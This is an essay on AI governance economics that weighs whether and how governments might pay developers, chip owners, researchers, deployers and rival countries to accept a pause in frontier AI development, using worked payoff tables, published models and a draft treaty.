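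He does ask for measures that would be worth a lot to Anthropic, including a binding rule that would also slow its competitors and keeping advanced chips away from China. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". DuPont similarly wanted limits on CFCs to apply to other producers, because the limits would then cost it less. Governments can provide this kind of help without paying developers, though they have to enforce the rule.

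Some critics think Amodei asks for too little restraint. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If he would not, rivals are only part of the obstacle, because he also believes that developers can build AI safely and that delay would deprive people of its benefits. Paying developers for lost revenue would not answer those objections.

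### Agreements that might be illegal

Developers in the United States could violate antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to slow down. The law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a court might see a coordinated pause that way. The agreement would then be illegal *per se*, so the companies could not defend it by showing that it made AI safer.

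The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and other developers are told, so they can stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Lawfare notes that the scheme has several versions, and that the risk varies with how firmly developers commit to pausing.

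Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says the same fear could deter companies from milder cooperation, such as testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when the public would clearly benefit. Felstead looks for ways to allow such cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. Amodei likewise wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

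According to Alberto, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September proposal. But President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and paying the companies would not have changed his mind.

### Two firms deciding whether to pause

An invented example shows why a company may refuse to pause alone but agree to pause with its rival. Two equally strong firms each decide whether to stop training for a year. If both continue, each gets 0, the baseline. If both pause, each loses 10 from late models and underused chips. If only one pauses, it loses 50 and its rival gains 30 by taking its customers.

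| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The firm continues | 0 | +30 |
| The firm pauses | −50 | −10 |
| Payment that makes pausing as good as continuing | 50 | 40 |

Without payment, each firm does better by continuing, whatever the other does. To make pausing the better choice whether or not the other firm pauses, the government has to offer each firm 50. If both accept, it pays 100 to cover losses of only 20, because each payment had to be large enough to protect a firm if its rival continued, even though both firms paused.

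A payment of 45 might also work, but it could produce no pause at all, because each firm will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If its rival pauses, a firm ends up with 35 by pausing and 30 by continuing. If it expects its rival to continue, pausing would leave it with −5, so it will continue too.

Now suppose the firms can make an agreement and inspectors check whether they keep it. A firm that cheats while its rival pauses gains 30 instead of losing 10, so an expected penalty of 40 removes the advantage. The firms still have to be willing to join, and joining costs each 10 compared with both continuing. A payment of 10 to each firm would cover that. If each firm thinks the lower risk of a catastrophe is worth 10 to it, neither needs a payment.

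| Arrangement | Expected penalty for cheating | Payment to each firm | Total cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment with no agreement | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Verified agreement | 40 | 10 | 20, plus inspection |
| Verified agreement between firms that value the lower risk at 10 | 40 | 0 | Inspection only |

A firm that wants lower risk has much less reason to pause alone than to pause with its rival, because a rival that continues can still cause the disaster. A developer can therefore sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to go first. Anthropic took roughly this position when it rewrote its policy in February.

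The example also shows how much legal protection could be worth. If each firm expects antitrust penalties of 20 for making the agreement, joining costs it 30 instead of 10. The government could compensate each firm for the extra 20, but making the agreement lawful would be cheaper.

The fine needed to deter a firm from cheating depends on how likely inspectors are to catch it. If the chance is one in two, a fine of 80 gives the expected penalty of 40. If it is one in ten, the fine has to be 400, which might be more than the firm could pay. Embedded evaluators could improve the odds of detection, but thezvi reports that developers have not given them quite the access they were promised, in order to protect company secrets. Limiting access this way can make a company's promises impossible to check, even if the company is honest.

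Now suppose a third firm, based abroad and outside the agreement, takes customers from the other two while they pause, so that each of them loses 35 instead of 10. The government would then have to pay each of the two up to 35 to join. Extending the agreement to the third firm would be cheaper if it were possible, but it might require a treaty.

### Models of a slower pace

Two mathematical models estimate how much a slowdown could improve safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below roughly 1 percent and to delay progress by no more than a year.

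Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took several key numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. These figures are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

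Under the main policy in the model, the developer starts by putting all its computing power into safety research and develops later. After a year it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half and use the rest for safety. If it puts all this spare capacity into safety research, the modeled risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

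Under the policy with the 13 percent loss, customers would lose all of the value in the first two years. Few companies could pay billions of dollars a month for computing and sell nothing for that long. If safety research works as well as Gan assumes in his main estimate, devoting seven and a half months to safety alone would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Even that would cost a company with Anthropic's third-quarter sales about $42 billion in revenue. Money would be an obstacle to such a plan, at least for any developer without large reserves.

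The results also depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. By the end of development, Gan's developer has to cut the danger to about one fifty-seventh of what it would be without protection, which means halving it nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months of full-time work, the developer needs about 17 of its 30 months. If each takes twice as long, it needs 34 months and cannot keep both promises, however much the government pays it.

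Rivals appear in this model only as a fixed deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models them in more detail, though as two countries rather than two companies. One country is six months ahead. The other gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows down as it catches up. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs about 12 months to draw level. A leader can therefore pause briefly on its own without being caught, but not for long.

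If both countries pause, each still has a reason to restart in secret, and computing power keeps growing. A secret programme started at the beginning of the pause could close the gap in 12 months, but one started two years later could do so in less than six. Each side would then have less time to respond to cheating, so the countries would need more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months.

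| Change to the agreement | How long the countries can keep it |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both verifiably carry out matching safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

Gan simply assumes what each country would gain from the pause and what monitoring would cost, so the exact dates mean little. The effect of cheaper monitoring is more believable, because it follows from a simple comparison of the cost of monitoring with the value of the agreement. A government with a fixed budget for a pause might therefore do better to spend it on inspectors and chip tracking than on compensating developers.

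### Who gains from a freeze

Many people suspected a commercial motive behind Amodei's first essay, which appeared about two months before Anthropic sold its shares. According to Alberto, some people called it a marketing ploy, while others thought it did not go nearly far enough. The timing does not show that Amodei was insincere, and he had argued for AI regulation for years. But if caution helps a company attract investors or recruits, it costs the company less, and the case for compensating the company is weaker.

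A more serious objection is that a freeze could protect the leading companies from competition. The best openly available models trail theirs by only about four months, according to figures that Yeni Şafak attributes to the research institute Epoch AI. Prices for AI text processing had also fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024. A leading developer facing close competitors and falling prices might welcome a rule that stopped everyone where they were.

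China's *Global Times* made a version of this objection, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The accusation has some basis, since he wants export controls on chips as well as a safety agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also favours measures against unauthorised *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic would benefit from all of these, even if they also made the world safer.

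Whether a pause helps the leaders depends on how the government writes it. If it stops every developer from training new models, a small company that is a year behind stays a year behind, but if it only caps capability, the small company can keep working until it reaches the same level as the leaders. In Gan's second model, a follower catches up with a halted leader in a year, so such a cap could eliminate the leaders' whole advantage.

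Safety requirements can still favour large companies under such a limit. Suppose testing and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but 10 percent for one that earns $500 million. Public money for testing might therefore help the smaller company more than compensation for lost sales would.

A leader's lost sales are also a poor measure of its loss. If every competitor also had to stop, the leader might keep customers it would otherwise have lost, and it could raise its prices or at least stop cutting them. In the two-firm example, the loss of 10 from a joint pause could then become a gain. A government that paid the leader for all its planned sales would be compensating it for sales it might never have made.

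## Who could be paid for AI restraint, and in what form

Many people besides the leading developers would lose money if AI development paused. Data centres might stand idle, businesses might lose a model they rely on, and researchers might lose their jobs. Paying a group makes sense if the money would change what its members do, or if they have a fair claim to it. Whether either is true varies a good deal from group to group.

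### Buying out the leading developers

Amodei does not ask for payment in his essays. A search of AI research papers published since the start of 2025 found no proposal to pay frontier developers directly for a pause, though one may exist elsewhere. One reason may be that money alone buys little restraint. In the two-firm example, paying each firm to pause without an agreement cost the government five times as much as paying both to join a verified agreement.

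OpenAI's charter promises, without asking for compensation, that the company will stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building human-level AI first, and will help that rival instead. Felstead treats this "Assist Clause" as a form of voluntary pausing. The promise committed OpenAI to little, since the company would largely decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) focuses more on investors, and argues that they have staked so much money on rapid development that they won't let the companies slow down. A government could offer to pay the investors to accept a slowdown, but their claim to compensation is weak because, much like Michelman's buyer of scenic land, most of them invested when the risk was already public. The developers themselves were warning about the danger at the time.

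Frontier developers are rich and created the risk, so they have no claim to compensation based on hardship or fairness. A government could still pay them to get a law passed, as Parliament paid the plantation owners in 1833, but it should first be sure that it can't pass the law without paying them.

A worse problem is that people might build dangerous systems in order to be paid to stop. If an investor can spend $2 billion on a dangerous model and expects the government to pay $3 billion to stop it, the project is profitable even with no customers. This is an extreme form of the investment distortion that Kaplow described. The Multilateral Fund dealt with it by refusing to pay for factories built after a certain date. A similar rule could exclude any training run that began after the government first proposed a pause. Legislators would have to choose a date already in the past, because announcing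 a future one would lead developers to rush to start training runs before it.

The federal government could afford to compensate one AI developer for a year of lost sales, though this is politically hard to imagine. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year. That is around 60 times what the United States had paid in federal bird flu indemnities by late 2024, but only about 1 percent of annual federal spending. A training pause would also leave most of those sales in place, because the company could keep selling its existing models.

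Compensating a company for its lost lead is much harder to afford, since full compensation for one company could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and its rivals would want the same. A government that wanted to pay something could cover only the costs it can check, such as contracts for chips that sit idle during the pause.

### Subsidised computing for safety work

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied cheaper computing power as a less direct form of payment. In their model, developers race to build a new AI system. Each divides its computing power between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everybody.

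The subsidy can backfire because a developer can use the same chips for either purpose. The model measures a developer's safety as the odds that it avoids causing a disaster:

odds = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A is how productive safety work is in general, and α is how much it gains from extra computing. Performance grows as the computing spent on it raised to the power β. The key term, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When identical developers all get cheaper computing, the chance of avoiding disaster falls if θ is greater than α/β.

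Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A subsidy then lets it double its computing for safety and for performance:

| How fast safety gets harder (θ) | Chance of avoiding disaster before | Chance after doubling all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 percent | 91.5 percent |
| 1 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 90 percent | 86 percent |

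In the last row, the developer would have to quadruple its safety computing, not just double it, to stay as safe as before. Nobody knows the real value of θ.

A very large subsidy to one developer, by contrast, can put it so far ahead that the others can't compete. It can then stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing on safety. In the model, there is no limit to how safe this could make the developer, but a government would be handing one company control of the technology, and the model leaves out new competitors and rivals that drop out. A modest subsidy is also risky. Jensen and colleagues found that helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because it closes the gap between them and intensifies the race.

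The government could pay only for safety work. But a developer that already uses ten units of computing for safety could accept ten free units, move its own ten to capability research, and do no more safety work than before. The subsidy would have to cover only work beyond the existing level, and someone would have to check that it did. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud companies can see whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Some genuine safety research also makes models more capable.

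The money could come from the AI industry rather than from general taxation. According to Gan, the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would fit the polluter-pays principle. In the model with θ above α/β, it would also help in a second way, because more expensive computing makes developers cut performance more than safety.

### Developers who pay for one another's disasters

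Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making frontier AI developers liable for one another's disasters rather than paying them for restraint. No developer could pay for a true catastrophe, so each ignores the part of the damage it could never cover. Under his scheme, if a developer caused a disaster and ran out of money, the others would have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, calculated by a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

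The scheme would pay victims, not developers who hold back, but it could give a developer's rivals a reason to pay that developer to hold back. In an invented example, firm A has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost 400, and it can pay only 100. If the disaster happened, firms B and C would have to pay the other 300.

| | Would pay after a disaster | Expected loss at 2 percent |
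|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 2 |
| Firm B | 200 | 4 |
| Firm C | 100 | 2 |

A pause that removed the risk would cost firm A 5 and save it only 2, so A carries on. B and C would save 6 between them, so they could pay A 4 to pause and all three would be better off. Without shared liability, the loss of 300 would fall on the victims. They are too many and too scattered to make A an offer, and most don't yet know that they will be victims.

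Competitors who pay a company to stop working are doing roughly what antitrust law exists to prevent. Friedman suggests writing an exemption for safety agreements into the statute. The prospect of payment would also give Firm A a reason to look more dangerous than it is, and Firms B and C might rather complain to a regulator than pay.

Friedman discusses the moral hazard that a developer might take less care if its rivals will help pay for the damage it causes. His simplest answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own funds first. The other companies' contributions could also be loans that it has to repay. The more serious limit is the size of the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than all the frontier developers could pay together, and nobody would be left to collect damages after human extinction.

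### Smaller developers and extra time

The most detailed plan for a long halt is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by the middle of 2025. The researchers set the limit low because training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computing produces a better model each year.

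A small company that wanted to train a model like those already on the market would have to stop too. It has a better claim to compensation than the leading companies, because it did less to create the danger and its model might add very little danger. Payment might keep the company in business, but it probably wouldn't change its behaviour much, because a training run of that size needs many chips and is fairly easy to detect once inspectors are monitoring them.

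Governments more often help small firms with time and lighter procedures. The European Union's AI Act gives them priority access to *regulatory sandboxes*, where they can test products under official supervision. It also caps their fines at the lower of two limits, while large companies face the higher one. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year.

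A delay works like a payment, because a company that can put off a €1 million cost for a year keeps the use of the money and may find a cheaper way to comply. The delay costs the treasury nothing. But the EU gave the extra time to large companies as well as small ones, and a company that had already spent the money gained nothing by complying early. Next time, that company may wait and lobby for another extension. A delay also prolongs the risk, as it did when Britain extended its deadline for removing Huawei equipment.

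### Buying and moving chips

The draft treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to house it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Large data centres would stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

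The treaty's articles don't provide for compensation, but an appendix suggests that governments could buy chips outright or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues rate such offers very useful for bringing in clusters of 16 to 100 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help at 10,000 or more. Officials can find the largest sites from satellite pictures and electricity use, so they don't need the owners to come forward. As with backyard poultry, payment helps most with the sites that inspectors are least able to see.

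A university department with 64 H100s would have about $2 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. It might happily sell, but someone who wants to train a model in secret could offer more to the people the programme most needs to reach. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million of these chips into China. If the holders could be persuaded to sell, buying back 100,000 would cost around $3 billion, which is small compared with the other sums in this field. The appendix also proposes buying broken chips at a reduced price and destroying them, so that nobody repairs them for a hidden cluster. The price matters here, as it did with dead birds, because a generous one would encourage people to collect scrap.

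Owners of large data centres may need no compensation. Anthropic must pay its suppliers for most of its idle chips anyway, so a government that compensated both Anthropic and its suppliers would pay for those chips twice. But the owners would lose heavily if the developers went bankrupt, or if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, because the treaty would then require the owners to switch them off. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States might centralise chips by using its power to take property, which would require it to pay for them.

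### Businesses that lose a model

A deployer usually reaches a model through the developer's servers. If a regulator orders the developer to switch the model off, the deployer can't keep using it, so paying the deployer doesn't affect compliance. Payment could matter when a business has downloaded a model and runs it on its own machines. The draft treaty doesn't try to recall such copies, because Scher and colleagues think it would be impossible to stop people using them.

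Whether it is fair to pay deployers is harder to decide. A clinic that uses a model to write up patients' notes did nothing to create the danger, like the traveller who sat near an infected passenger. But it chose to depend on one supplier in an industry where companies often withdraw old models anyway. If the clinic needed three months to switch systems, and temporary typists cost 20,000 a month in the meantime, then three months' notice or access to the previous version of the model would save it 60,000 without any public money. If the danger is too urgent for notice, the developer could owe its customers a refund under their contracts. Public help could then be reserved for services such as hospitals, where an interruption would harm patients.

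Customers can also lose service without a ban, if developers move computing from serving them to safety research. Gan models a developer that starts with 50 percent of its computing devoted to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Gan again assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 51 percent in the model if customers give up the equivalent of about two months' service over an 18-month period.

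The alternative is to take the computing from capability research, which delays better models but leaves customers with more service now. In Gan's calculations, customers lose less this way once capability research uses more than about 64 percent of the computing. In one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that may have been safety work or internal use, but the figure suggests that developers could do far more safety research without taking much from the businesses that rely on them.

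### Researchers and contractors

The draft treaty would ban some kinds of AI research as well as large training runs, and a researcher who loses her job could take what she knows to a secret project. Paying her could make that less likely. After the Soviet Union broke up, other governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues offer this as a precedent. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers.

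Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million a year each to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, less than a tenth of one leading developer's annual sales. Many would accept far less, especially if they could move to safety research or medical applications. Some might refuse any sum because they believe in the work. The programme would also need a list of who had been doing restricted research before the ban, so that other people could not claim to be researchers just to get the money.

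It is doubtful that these researchers *deserve* the money, since many are well paid and own shares in the companies that created the risk. Contractors paid by the hour to grade a model's answers have a better claim but much less power, because they rarely have information worth hiding. A pause could end their income within days, so, like the waiter in quarantine, they need prompt wage replacement for a limited time.

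### What to offer other countries

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting sales of advanced chips. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a 2026 proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes giving China access to the world's chips on equal terms in exchange for its agreement to limit the use of AI to automate AI research.

The argument is that without a deal, China's best hope of catching up with fewer chips is to find more efficient methods, perhaps with AI's help. If a deal banned this research and kept the chip controls, China would lose that hope and get nothing in return, so it would do better to refuse. The proposal would keep the controls until both sides sign, because lifting them earlier would remove China's incentive to sign.

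This kind of payment costs the American treasury nothing, and chipmakers would gain from it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if it could. At the 2025 price of an H100, those sales would total over $60 billion.

Above all, the United States would be giving up its lead. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that Chinese systems could draw level or move ahead, and argues that neither country will sign a deal that lets the other pull far ahead. Compensating China with chips is also risky, because if the deal collapsed after two years, the United States couldn't take them back and China could use them to restart faster. The nuclear treaties that the proposal cites as a model had the opposite effect, since each side gave up weapons and neither received any. Delivering the chips in stages,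 to facilities that both countries can inspect, would reduce the risk.

China may not need to be paid much to accept a pause that also binds the United States. In Gan's two-country model, a joint pause leaves both better off because each faces less risk of catastrophe and spends less on development while keeping its share of power. But each country lacks confidence that the other will comply, and offering chips as compensation doesn't provide that confidence.

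Countries with no frontier developers would have little to stop, but they would give up the chance to build an industry later. The draft treaty would let members buy and make AI chips under supervision, and would presume that non-members can't. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement, with technical help for countries that join. Offers like these could bring in a country that wants access to AI more than it wants to lead. They might fail with a government that wants the most powerful systems whatever the consequences, as North Korea wanted nuclear weapons. Poorer countries also have a fair claim to some benefit, since they did little to create this danger, just as India and China had done little to damage the ozone layer by 1987.

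### Paying for bad news

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model is in much the same position as the poultry keeper with a few dead birds. Suppose that reporting it leads a regulator to halt the release, which costs the developer 500. If it says nothing, there is some chance that outsiders will discover the danger, and then it loses the 500 and pays a fine as well. The fine needed to make reporting the cheaper choice varies enormously with the other terms:

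| Chance that outsiders find it | Cost of the halt | Refund for reporting | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 20 percent | 500 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 80 percent | 500 | 0 | 125 |
| 20 percent | 100, because rivals must stop similar work | 0 | 400 |

A refund helps, but embedded evaluators who usually find the danger anyway help much more. Full compensation would be a mistake, as it is for livestock, because a developer that lost nothing would have less reason to avoid building the dangerous ability.

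The last row of the table resembles Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test at one company leads the others to stop similar work. The company that reports the failure doesn't fall behind its competitors, and taxpayers pay nothing. Felstead notes that companies don't violate antitrust law when they stop because a law requires it, so legislation would remove the main legal risk. A company that had fallen behind might exaggerate a danger to hold back the leader, which is a good reason to have outsiders repeat the test before anyone else has to stop.

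California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law sets no minimum safety standards and doesn't specify what the summaries must contain. A company can therefore have less to report if it looks less hard for danger, like a worker who avoids a COVID-19 test. The law does protect confidential information, which spares developers some of the embarrassment and commercial harm of reporting. Required tests would address the rest of the problem better than payment, because a developer couldn't avoid a result by choosing not to look.

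Developers could reasonably get protection from fines when they report quickly, and a promise that the regulator will review the halt by a fixed date. Protection from lawsuits by people the model has already harmed is harder to defend, because it would move the loss from the company to its victims.

Employees may know about a danger that their company hasn't reported. Suppose a researcher owns $3 million in shares and expects them to lose a third of their value if she speaks up. She would lose $1 million on top of the damage to her career, so protection from dismissal covers only part of her risk. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation and offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider cash rewards but worry that these could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. That worry is much weaker when an employee reports to her own government, which could pay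 her a share of the company's fine.
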